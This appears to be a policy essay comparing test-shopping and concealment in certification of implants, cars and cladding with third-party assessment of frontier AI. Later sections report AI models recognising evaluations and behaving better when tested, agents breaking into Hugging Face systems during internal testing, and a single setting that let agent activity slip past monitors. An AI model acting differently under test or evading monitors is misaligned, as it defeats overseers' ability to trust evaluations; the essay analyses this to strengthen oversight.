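One of them also told the reporters that only one file in 250 had failed. TÜV Austria explained that manufacturers correct their files until the reviewers are satisfied, and that the single failure was a manufacturer that had given up. The pass rate is equally compatible with lax reviewing, so we would need to know what changed between attempts. A manufacturer that adds a missing sterility test has improved the evidence, but one that sends the same implant to the laboratory for the fifth time has only given it another chance to pass.

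### What five hidden tries are worth

Suppose a test passes an unsafe product with probability 0.2. If the maker can take five independent tests in private and show only a pass, the chance of getting at least one is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The effect on buyers depends on how common unsafe products are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 products are unsafe, and a test passes 95% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones. If each product is tested once, 855 safe products and 20 unsafe ones pass, so 2.3% of the products that pass are unsafe. If every maker can test a product up to five times and hide the failures, almost all of the 900 safe products pass, along with about 67 unsafe ones, and the unsafe share triples to 7%.

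A buyer who knows about the failures can draw a very different conclusion from a pass than a buyer who doesn't. The probability of failing once and then passing is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for an unsafe product and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for a safe one. Among the 1,000 products, 16 unsafe ones and about 43 safe ones would have this record.

| What the buyer knows about an unchanged product | Chance that it is unsafe |
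|---|---|
| It passed the only test it took | 2.3% |
| It passed, perhaps after as many as four hidden failures | 7% |
| It failed once, then passed | 27% |

So a single disclosed failure tells the buyer a great deal, which is also why a maker would rather hide it.

These figures assume that the tries are independent, but repeated tests of the same product seldom are. If a flaw makes a product fail every time, the maker gains nothing by repeating the test. Suppose half of the unsafe products have a flaw that the test always catches, and the other half pass 40% of the time. A single test still passes 20% of unsafe products, but only 46% pass at least once in five tries, and about 5% of the products with a pass are unsafe. If every repeat were certain to give the same result, five tries would pass no more unsafe products than one.

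When assessors' results are correlated, a client gains less by shopping among them, but a ministry also learns less from honest repeat assessments. If five assessors use the same test set and all miss the same flaw, the ministry gets little more assurance than it would from one.

A maker who knows which assessors are lenient can do better than one who tries them at random. Suppose five assessors would pass an unsafe product with probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 50%. Choosing at random gives the maker a 20% chance of passing at the first attempt. Going straight to the most lenient assessor raises that to 50%, and if the product passes, the maker has no earlier failures to hide.

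### What the law does about it

EU law has three rules against shopping among notified bodies.

A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. Under the AI Act, a provider that applies to a notified body must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another. This prevents a client from running several assessments in parallel and keeping only the most favourable.

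Notified bodies must also tell one another about approvals they have refused, suspended or withdrawn. The Medical Device Regulation extends this duty to applications that the manufacturer withdraws before a decision, which matters because manufacturers can usually tell when a refusal is coming. A manufacturer that then applies to another body must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawals. The AI Act's duty concerns approvals and certificates, so a provider that withdraws its application before a decision may leave less of a record.

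Finally, a manufacturer that already holds a certificate can change its notified body, but this requires a written agreement setting when the old certificate ends and which documents pass to the new body. The agreement stops the manufacturer from keeping two certificates and using whichever is more convenient. The new body can also read about the old one's concerns in the documents it receives.

There is little evidence that these rules work, and some of it is discouraging. Earlier EU directives already required notified bodies to share refusals. Mesh Medical Device News Desk notes that the 2012 reporters showed their hip implant to several bodies when the law did not allow it, apparently without getting into trouble. However, they made only one full application, so the ban on parallel applications may not have covered their talks with the other bodies.

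More encouragingly, BSI told *Radar* that some manufacturers had moved to it from other notified bodies, and that these transfers had shown a few of those bodies to be applying the requirements unevenly. BSI said it had pressed the British regulator to deal with this. A transfer can therefore expose a lenient assessor, although BSI had a commercial reason to say that its rivals were lax. All of this predates the 2017 regulation, so it is weak evidence of how well the stricter rules work now.

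None of the three rules stops a maker from going to the most lenient body first. The only ways to prevent that are to take the choice away from the client, as pooled assignment would, or to get rid of the lenient bodies. European governments got rid of some. According to the record in Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*, the health minister, Edith Schippers, told the Dutch parliament the day after the mandarin broadcast that ten notified bodies had already lost the right to approve devices.

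### The best of ten model variants

AI developers can repeat tests much faster than implant makers, because they can produce another version of a model in days and an automated evaluation may take only hours. Public leaderboards make repeated testing particularly tempting. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by the votes of visitors, who see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and others, criticised the site for letting some developers test variants privately before a release and publish only the score they liked. Dave and colleagues cite it as evidence that leaderboard manipulation is now a documented problem.

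Suppose a developer enters ten equally good variants, and chance moves each measured rating up or down by about 10 points (one standard error). The best of the ten will on average score about 15 points above its true level. If a rival enters one equally good model, the developer has a 10 in 11 chance of scoring higher, since each of the 11 entries is equally likely to get the top score.

Dave and colleagues build this behaviour into a computer simulation of the market for AI evaluations. Each simulated developer publishes its highest score so far on a benchmark, so the published score can rise through luck but never fall. In the simulation, as in real tests, random error shrinks as the number of questions grows. With four times as many votes per variant, the bonus in the Arena example would fall from 15 points to about eight.

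Real variants differ in quality, and choosing the best one is ordinary product development. A developer that tries ten and releases the winner has probably improved its product. But the winner's score is partly luck, and the developer may release something else. A leaderboard can address both problems by asking the developer to commit to one variant, scoring that variant again with new votes, and publishing only the second score along with the number of variants tried. Selection doesn't inflate the new score, because the developer chose the variant before seeing it.

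Keeping benchmark questions secret is a common remedy for cheating. It makes it harder to train a model on the answers, but it doesn't stop a developer from reporting only its luckiest run. Secrecy may also be unreliable against the problem it is meant to solve. In simulations by Dave and colleagues, when evaluators withheld their questions and the weights they gave to different skills, the gap between scores and users' satisfaction narrowed on most benchmarks but widened on a few. Dave and colleagues present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

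### Reports nobody sees and questions nobody asks

A company can hide a private assessment more easily than a leaderboard entry. The confidentiality terms in OpenAI's 2025 contracts, for instance, would have allowed it to commission several assessments and release only one. There is no evidence that it did, but outsiders could not have known.

A developer may leave a report unpublished for reasons other than a bad result, such as that it describes a security hole or that the model never went on sale. But if every published report is favourable and readers don't know how many others exist, they are like a buyer who can't see a product's failed tests.

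Narrowing the scope of a test is harder to object to, because every test leaves something out. It becomes shopping when the client excludes the part it expects to fail and then advertises the result as if it covered the whole product. AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents, is open to this because the vendor decides what to submit. A company could have its customer-service agent assessed with read-only access to accounts and then sell a version that issues refunds. The certificate could then be of little use to the buyer even if the assessor made no mistakes.

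Kalkar and colleagues propose that each assessment should state the version assessed, the permitted and excluded uses, the outside tools and systems involved, and the people who make the final decisions. It would also list what the assessor did not review and explain how that limits the conclusion. A buyer could then compare this record with the product on offer. The record would be more useful if it also named whoever asked for each exclusion, since the same gap can arise because the assessor lacked time or because the client refused access. Transluce plans to publish what it asked OpenAI for and what OpenAI declined, which would reveal some of this.

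Lawmakers could also take the decision about scope away from developers. Kalkar and colleagues want legislators to set the criteria for which systems need outside assessment, such as how severe and reversible the harm could be, and assessors to apply those criteria consistently. They would not let assessors decide which risks deserve regulation.

Recent American laws do little about shopping so far. Kalkar and colleagues report that California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets assessors earn an official designation but does not require developers to use a designated assessor. A companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. A list of auditors helps a buyer check that a firm is genuine, but it doesn't show whether a developer hired three firms on the list and published only one of their reports.

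### Registering an assessment before it starts

The obvious remedy is to register the assessments as well as the assessors. Medicine adopted this for clinical trials, where drug companies had often published successful trials and withheld others. Leading medical journals now refuse to publish a trial unless its investigators registered it before enrolling the first patient.

An AI developer and its assessor would each file a short entry before testing began. It would list the two parties, the model version, the question, the method, the number of planned runs and the rule for stopping. A red team can state how long it will search and what will count as a success, even though it can't list attacks it has not yet invented. When the work ended, both parties would add the outcome. If the work was abandoned or unpublished, they would say so and give a reason. Requiring entries from both makes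 it harder for either to leave one out.

The Slovak "consultations" show why the timing of registration matters. If the duty to register began only when the parties signed a contract for a full assessment, a developer could send its documents to five firms for a preliminary opinion and register only the firm that gave the most favourable one. It would be better for the duty to begin when an assessor first receives the model or confidential documents about it. Enquiries about prices and availability could stay unregistered.

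Entries about unreleased models would reveal commercial plans, so a regulator or another trusted body could keep them sealed until release, or for a fixed period if the developer cancels the model. Details of security flaws could stay sealed until someone has fixed them. The number of assessments could still become public fairly soon.

The main objection is that registration would discourage voluntary testing. A developer that doesn't have to hire outside testers takes a bigger risk in hiring them if a bad result will become public. Developers with the most reason to expect a bad result would probably be the first to stop hiring them. The public would lose out, because developers can fix flaws they find through confidential tests.

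This objection is strong against requiring developers to register every test, including the thousands of internal runs that engineers use to find bugs. It is weaker against a rule that lets a developer cite an outside assessment to customers or a government only if it registered that assessment in advance and lists the others it commissioned on the same question. Under that rule, a developer that only wants to find and fix flaws could still hire a red team confidentially, as long as it never used the results as proof of safety.

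Some developers would rehearse in private before registering, but this would do limited harm. If chance affects each run independently, an unsafe model that has passed a rehearsal still has only a 20% chance of passing the registered test. Rehearsal mainly helps a cheat find out which assessor is lenient or which version does well on a particular test. So once a developer decides to cite a favourable result, the list should include earlier outside assessments on the same question, even confidential ones.

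The objection is much weaker where assessment is compulsory, since a developer can't avoid registration by declining to be assessed. Illinois will require annual audits, and a federal bill introduced in July 2026 would require large frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months. Lawmakers could easily add registration to these requirements. Where assessment is voluntary, a few developers could start by registering their own engagements and see whether customers begin to ask the others why they have not.

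## How can a product pass the test and still be unsafe?

A register of assessments would show a buyer how many tests a product had taken, but not whether the product on sale behaves as it did in those tests. A client can pass even a careful assessment by misleading the assessor. Volkswagen did so with software in its cars' engine computers. Makers of building materials in Britain used an altered test wall, an out-of-date report and missing results, and some of their products were installed on Grenfell Tower.

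### Clean on the rollers

Regulators used to test a car's exhaust emissions almost entirely indoors. A driver ran the car on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds, which made results comparable between cars and laboratories. The European test took 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres. The driven wheels turned, but the driver did not steer.

Software can easily detect a test this predictable. In its September 2015 notice of violation, the US Environmental Protection Agency described how Volkswagen's software recognized the official test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. During the test, the car ran its pollution controls in full. On the road, it switched to a setting that released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs. Running the controls in full on the road would have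 used more fuel or exhaust-cleaning fluid, which customers would have noticed.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, exposed the cheat without looking for it. It expected American diesels to do well because US limits were strict, and hoped to hold them up as an example to Europe. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable analysers in three cars and drove them around California, and took one of them to Seattle and back. They reported in May 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Yet both Volkswagens had passed when tested on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory.

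The contrast mattered more than the road figures alone, because steep hills, heavy traffic or a faulty analyser can all produce a high reading. Volkswagen offered explanations of this kind for more than a year. It also recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested the updated cars, found that they still polluted too much on the road, and kept asking why. Volkswagen admitted the truth in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its diesels for the following year. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

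The engineers needed nothing from Volkswagen except cars that anyone could buy or rent. European officials could have tested cars the same way, and to some extent they had. The European Commission's research centre reported in 2011 that diesels emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and work on an official road test began that year. But the excess emissions didn't prove that anyone had cheated, and a car that passed the laboratory test was legal to sell.

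The EU introduced the road test for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. A portable analyser on the car measures its emissions during 90 to 120 minutes of driving in town, country and motorway traffic. No two trips are the same, so software can't recognise the test by matching the journey to a fixed schedule. The variation also makes results less repeatable, and lawmakers made a generous allowance for that. A diesel limited to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the laboratory could at first emit 2.1 times as much on the road, or 168 milligrams. Lawmakers later cut the factor to 1.43. The test also covers only certain ranges of temperature and altitude, so a maker could still design a car that pollutes much more outside them.

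### The walls that passed

On 14 June 2017 a fire in Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building with foam insulation and, in front of it, aluminium panels with a polyethylene core. The panels were the main reason the flames spread so fast up the outside. The public Grenfell Tower Inquiry published its final report in September 2024, and much of it explains how such materials reached the market with documents that made them look safe for tall buildings. EU rules governed part of this trade, since Britain was still a member and the insulation boards carried CE marks, but the large fire test and the most important certificates were British.

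In that test, known as BS 8414, a laboratory builds a full-scale section of outside wall, lights a fire at the bottom to simulate one breaking out of a window, and measures how the fire spreads. The result applies only to that combination of materials, so it doesn't cover a wall with the same insulation behind different cladding.

Celotex, which made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, failed the test in early 2014 with its foam board RS5000. It passed on a second attempt that May, after placing fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards at critical points in the test wall. The laboratory, the Building Research Establishment (BRE), did not mention these boards in its report, and Celotex sold RS5000 as acceptable for buildings over 18 metres. The Inquiry called this a dishonest scheme and found the BRE complicit in it.

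Kingspan's K15 insulation covered a small part of the tower. A wall containing K15 had passed a test in 2005, and Kingspan told the market that K15 was therefore suitable for tall buildings in general, whatever else was in the wall. Kingspan changed the product in 2006, and walls with the new version performed disastrously in tests in 2007 and 2008. It kept using the 2005 test report to sell K15 and did not withdraw the report until October 2020.

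Arconic made the cladding panels used on Grenfell Tower. Builders could rivet the panels flat or fold them into hollow trays called cassettes, as they did at Grenfell. Arconic knew from its tests that the cassettes burned far more fiercely than the riveted panels, but it did not give those results to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies building products. The BBA's 2008 certificate covered the panels but included no warning about the difference.

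Kingspan has acknowledged serious past failings but says they did not cause the Grenfell Tower fire. Arconic denies that it concealed information or sold an unsafe product.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry blamed the testing and certification bodies nearly as much as the manufacturers. It found that the BRE's work on outside walls had suffered for years from poor reporting, weak oversight and a lack of scientific rigour, and that staff had advised Kingspan and Celotex on how best to meet the test criteria. A notified body for medical devices may not give its clients such advice. The BBA's contract should have kept it informed of changes to a product, but the BBA was so anxious to accommodate its customers that it didn't enforce the contract. The UK's accreditation body had accredited both organisations, and the Inquiry concluded that it relied too much on their candour. An accreditation assessor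 who read the BRE's procedures would have had no reason to suspect that boards were hidden behind the cladding.

Volkswagen's emissions test was run properly, but the car was designed to cheat it. In the Celotex case, the laboratory knew what was in the test wall, and a second laboratory could not have found the problem just by reading the report. It would have had to rebuild the wall with materials bought in a shop.

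### Samples, surprise visits and invoices

The assessor should therefore choose the sample. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, notified bodies test devices from the production line and can also take them from the market. If one implant in ten contains the wrong silicone, a random sample of ten has about a 65% chance of including at least one bad implant (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance. If the factory manager picks the implants, the chance may be zero however large the sample is.

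The Inquiry similarly recommended that makers of building products hand over a product's full testing history before certification, and that the certificate include the test results that support it. If Kingspan had complied, this would have revealed its failures of 2007 and 2008.

Unannounced audits are meant to catch factories that follow the rules only when they expect an auditor. PIP, the French implant maker, hid its industrial silicone before audits that it knew were coming. The Commission recommended surprise visits in 2013, and the regulation now requires them, but the minimum is only one every five years, on top of yearly audits that the maker can prepare for. If a factory used a forbidden material on half of its working days and couldn't hide it when an auditor arrived, one surprise visit would have a 50% chance of finding it, and five would have a 97% chance. Even so, an auditor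 who stays for a day or two sees only a little of what the factory makes.

Invoices cover the whole year, so they can show whether a manufacturer bought enough approved material for everything it sold. For implants and other devices in the highest risk class, the notified body must, where appropriate, check that the quantities of critical materials match the number of finished devices. If a manufacturer sold 40,000 implants with 300 grams of gel in each, it needed 12 tonnes. If its records show purchases of 5 tonnes of approved silicone and no large stock from earlier years, the other 7 tonnes came from somewhere else. A manufacturer can forge its invoices, but they can be checked against the supplier's copies.

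These checks don't help much if the product has changed openly and everyone keeps using the old certificate. A device maker must tell its notified body about planned changes that could affect safety, and wait for approval. The AI Act likewise requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk AI system. It exempts changes that the provider planned and described in the original assessment, such as a system that keeps learning within stated limits. This exemption is sensible because otherwise every routine update would need a new certificate. The weak point in both laws is that the maker usually decides first whether a change is big enough to report, and K15 shows how a maker with a good certificate may decide.

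### Which model did the assessor test?

An AI model can change within a week, far sooner than a typical implant. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model and the software around it, and people start to use it differently. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically if any of them no longer holds. Things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, would get thorough periodic reviews. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated checks would monitor the parts that change daily.

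Some of the conditions are easy to check. A developer can compute cryptographic hashes of the model's weights, its standing instructions and its safety filters. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in a file changes. An assessor could print the hashes in its report, and someone with access to the live system could check whether they still matched. A new hash shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters. To test that, the developer could rerun a fixed set of the assessor's tests and call the assessor back if the results differed by more than chance would explain. The assessor should keep some of its tests secret, or the developer could adjust the update until it passed them.

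Outside testers also often work with a version that the public never gets. In its account of incidents during outside hacking tests, OpenAI says the UK AI Security Institute had turned on internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. The institute wanted conditions closer to a real attacker's and, like the testers of GPT-5, wanted to measure what the model could do without its safeguards. Removing safeguards makes a model look more dangerous, unlike Celotex's changes to its wall, which were meant to make the product look safer.

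What a reader can infer from a test depends on whether the model's filters were on. If a model can't help with an attack when its filters are off, it probably can't when they are on, unless the released version has better tools. If it refuses when its filters are on, the result holds only while the filters stay in place and work. A developer that passes a test with strict filters and then loosens them because customers complain about refusals is like a builder who removes the fire-resistant boards from a wall after it passes a fire test. The test report should therefore state which safeguards were active, and the developer should treat a weaker filter as a substantial change even if the model is identical.

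### When a model recognises the test

Some models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Apollo Research lists this "evaluation awareness" among the reasons why testing shortly before release is not enough. According to its pilot announcement, its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their switch on purpose, but a model can learn one without any developer intending it, because test scenarios differ from ordinary work in many small ways and training can teach the model to respond to those differences.

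More testing doesn't solve this. If u is how often a model misbehaves in real use and r is the share of tests that it recognises, and it always behaves well in those, then

observed rate = u × (1 − r)

If a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, it will misbehave in only 0.2% of tests. A thousand tests will turn up about two failures instead of 20. Running ten thousand tests will measure the 0.2% rate more precisely but won't reveal the 2% rate.

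The West Virginia engineers' method suggests a better approach, measuring the same thing in the test and in use and comparing the results. For a model, the measurements in use come from records of ordinary work, such as what AI agents did on the developer's own computers outside staged tests. Assessors can also build tests out of real tasks, which gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Reading a model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested helps too, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

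A gap between a model's rate on the test and its rate on real tasks would not prove that the model was hiding anything, since real tasks may be harder or easier than the test. High emissions from a car driven on a Californian hill did not prove fraud either, but they gave the regulator a reason to keep asking questions. An AI assessor can make the same kind of comparison for a public model by using it as customers do, but if only the developer's staff can use the model, the records of its use are inside the company.

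### Outsiders inside the developer

In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Inspectors of banks, nuclear plants and meat producers have long worked on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues for doing the same at AI companies and describes two early examples, both involving METR. A third, longer one ended in October.

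| When, in 2026 | Where | Who and how long | What they examined | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic | One METR employee, three weeks | Systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents | Covered only some of the monitoring systems |
| July and August | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, six days on site | How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing | No chance to query the model; no direct access to relevant infrastructure data |
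| 12 August to 29 October | Anthropic | METR staff equal to two and a half full-time people | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Anthropic dropped one planned check and redacted most of the key evidence |

The March pilot is the best argument for working on site. METR found that changing a single setting on a computer made Anthropic's software misclassify the activity of its own agents, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic could have built a copy of its monitoring system for outsiders to test remotely, but the copy might not have included the setting, in which case the testers would have missed the flaw.

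A comparison like the one for silicone could have revealed that activity was escaping the monitors. If the servers show that agents produced 50 billion tokens (pieces of text) in a month and the monitors received 41 billion, someone has to account for the other 9 billion. An embedded assessor could run this check every week without reading any secrets, as long as the server total comes from a system outside the control of the people who run the monitors.

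The visit to OpenAI shows why the assessor needs to choose the sample. METR and Redwood Research asked how OpenAI had compiled the records it gave them, then requested a more comprehensive set because the first had limitations. There was still far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Bot Mutiny also reports on a three-week exercise in which the two groups found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. A factory auditor would normally check whether the maker had corrected a fault, and an embedded assessor needs enough time to do the same.

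Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says in the article that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. She has a point, since an assessor who spends months in the building without a clear question may leave with impressions that nobody can check.

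The arrangement's biggest weakness is that the developer can narrow it at any time. Midway through the autumn assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but METR could only report the change. A device maker that closed its purchasing records halfway through an audit would risk losing its certificate.

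*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a reasonable default for access. Assessors would see whatever employees who do similar risk assessments, or senior alignment researchers, can see. They would also get anything else they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. None of the arrangements at OpenAI appears to go this far, and Transluce says its access there is not "employee-like". It hopes for broader access in a further assessment in early 2027.

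The same work lists unannounced assessments as an option. These would be easier to arrange than surprise factory visits, because an assessor who already works on site and has system access can open last night's logs. The developer would have to agree in advance not to ask what the assessor planned to look at each day.

### Who decides what the public reads?

METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Readers can check part of the reasoning, which uses Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

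Readers can't check the rest because, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. The details about bottlenecks may be the greatest loss, because bottlenecks would help determine whether the acceleration continues. METR also guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and the public has to take much of that on trust.

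METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing it might not have settled the matter, but other researchers could have argued for a different interpretation. The redactions remove this check where METR's judgement mattered most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the one it was allowed to make. That may be true, but if it were false, nobody outside could show it. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have been released without them.

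Still, METR's readers are far better off than Kingspan's customers, who did not know that the failed tests existed. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Its other reports also suggest that a right to redact need not silence an assessor:

- METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.
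- In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and said that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, to the small sample and the framing of a survey on how people used the model.
- METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested its open model gpt-oss. OpenAI had it remove a comparison between a draft and the published paper, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR says that its conclusions did not change.

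The third example matters more than it appears to, because METR had used the comparison to discuss how OpenAI followed up on one of METR's recommendations. Without it, people have less evidence about whether developers listen to their assessors, and no security risk is apparent.

Developers have real reasons for secrecy. Anthropic says some of the information behind its safety work could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as how it trains its models and how much computing power it uses. Its reason for the autumn redactions was that the material could speed up other developers. That reason is commercial but may also concern safety, since a discovery that speeds up AI research would help careless companies too. Outsiders can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction, and Anthropic may not always know either.

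Assessors can also leak confidential information. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and, in May, tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, but considered both incidents near-misses. To limit the damage from a leak, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

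Working on site removes some of these risks, because the material can stay on the developer's computers and nobody has to send an access key over the internet. But it adds others, because assessors in an office can overhear conversations and see screens unrelated to their task, and they may later join a competitor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests separate rooms, company laptops, checks on what leaves the building, and a waiting period before an assessor can join a rival. US law imposes a one-year wait before certain senior bank examiners can work for a bank they have supervised. An AI assessor under a similar rule might pose less risk to trade secrets than the developer's own engineers, who can often move to a competitor immediately.

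The legal worry is harder to remove. A developer may fear that an assessor's notes will one day help someone sue it, and a US court has already ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. While embedded assessment is voluntary, developers can avoid this risk by not inviting assessors in.

Several compromises would protect the secrets while withholding less from readers. The simplest is to write down the permitted grounds for redaction before the work starts. These could allow a developer to remove details that would help an attacker or a competitor, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. Anthropic's right to redact METR's work covered any non-public information, which includes nearly everything an embedded assessor learns.

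Redactions could also expire. A training method that gives Anthropic an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year, and the developer could then publish the missing passages unless it gave a new reason not to. This would come too late for anyone deciding what to do about the current models, but readers could check whether the assessor had interpreted the evidence fairly. An assessor that expects this check has a reason to be careful.

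A second assessor, from a different organisation, could also read the unredacted report under the same confidentiality terms and state publicly whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. This would have suited METR's autumn assessment well, because the doubt there is more about interpretation than honesty. The second assessor would need enough time with the data to find grounds for disagreement, and the developer should not be the only one choosing the assessor.

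Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to a regulator, and giving the public a redacted version. They also propose using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share, though METR's trouble with unreliable agents at OpenAI is a reason for caution. A board can act on what it reads, but it is responsible for the company whose conduct is in question. Mowshowitz would rather have the US Congress see the full report, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena may work once, but a developer that expects another will be more careful about what it lets an assessor see. A standing duty to give a regulator the full text, with penalties for leaks, would be more predictable for both sides.

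*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists the option of an exit clause that lets a developer withdraw before the assessor publishes anything. Such a clause would do more harm than good. It might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also make test-shopping easy, because the company could read the draft before deciding whether to withdraw. A developer that insists on one should at least have to register the assessment and let the assessor say who ended it.

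## Who pays when a certified product causes harm?

People hurt by a defective product normally claim against its maker. If the maker is bankrupt, they look for anyone else who helped the product reach the market and still has money. Thousands of women with breast implants from the French firm PIP therefore sued TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified PIP's quality system and implant design. French courts have mostly found TÜV Rheinland at fault, while German courts have dismissed every claim against it.

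### Twenty thousand implants and no approved gel

The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, gives the fullest account of the facts. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In March 2004 it also certified the design of PIP's silicone implants, which were supposed to contain a gel from the American supplier NuSil. By then PIP had been using an unapproved gel for well over a year. The industrial silicone was seven times cheaper than medical silicone, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland* (2017).

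PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records, and its employees hid the gel whenever they heard an audit was coming. According to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, TÜV Rheinland checked PIP 13 times between 1997 and 2010 without discovering the fraud.

However, PIP did not alter the records of its NuSil orders. The orders fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP ordered no NuSil gel, although it made about 20,000 of the implants that year. If each held 300 grams, they would have needed six tonnes of gel. TÜV Rheinland's auditors were in the factory in November 2004 and checked the purchasing department at audits from then until 2009.

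French health inspectors found the unapproved gel in March 2010. It could cause inflammation, and the implants were at risk of rupturing early, so the health ministry advised women to have them removed even if they had no symptoms. PIP went into liquidation two weeks after the inspection. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence and died in 2019.

There was little money for the victims. PIP's insurer, Allianz, had limited its cover to €3 million, or about €460 per victim according to the French legal study *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*. The policy also covered only harm in France. The EU's Court of Justice accepted that restriction in 2020, as Neumann explains in *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“*, so German patients could not claim on the policy.

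In *PIP breast implants* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says that its job as notified body was to certify PIP's quality system and that it never tested the implants. It says its auditors received complete but false documentation from PIP, and the criminal courts convicted Mas of defrauding TÜV Rheinland as well as the patients. In court, TÜV Rheinland added that professional standards required only sampling. It said that comparing gel orders with implants would have meant finding the right orders among those for many materials and allowing for old stock and cancellations. It also argued that about 0.04% of PIP's implants ruptured between 2002 and 2007, and that this was normal for the industry.

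The rupture rate is a good argument because it means the implants' record gave little warning until late 2009. The accounting argument is weaker. It might excuse an auditor who missed a 20% shortfall, but an auditor could notice a year without any orders without doing a complicated reconciliation. PIP could have been using up old stock, but the Cour de cassation accepted that simply asking NuSil about its deliveries would have shown whether it was.

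### No duty to look, but a duty to react

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland and lost in the lower courts. The appeal court thought announced visits had been enough, according to a notice from Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, 2018). The Federal Court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the 1993 medical devices directive required of a notified body.

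In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the maker's business records. But if the body had evidence that a device might not comply with the directive, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that these obligations existed partly to protect patients, but that each country's own law determined whether a patient could get damages for a breach.

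This test could favor auditors who check less. The warning sign at PIP was in the purchase records, which a notified body had no general duty to read. An auditor who never opened them would have had no warning sign to act on, and so perhaps no liability. TÜV Rheinland faced liability in France partly because its auditors had looked at those records.

The 2017 regulation largely solved this for implants by requiring surprise visits and checks on critical materials. AI assessors have no comparable list of compulsory checks. If a court applied the Schmitt test to them, a team with months of access to a developer's logs could face far more liability than a team that received a finished model for a week. This would give assessors a perverse incentive to ask for less access.

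### Germany says no, France goes back and forth

In June 2017, the Federal Court (Bundesgerichtshof) rejected Schmitt's claim in *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie*. The lower courts had found no warning sign that TÜV Rheinland should have acted on.

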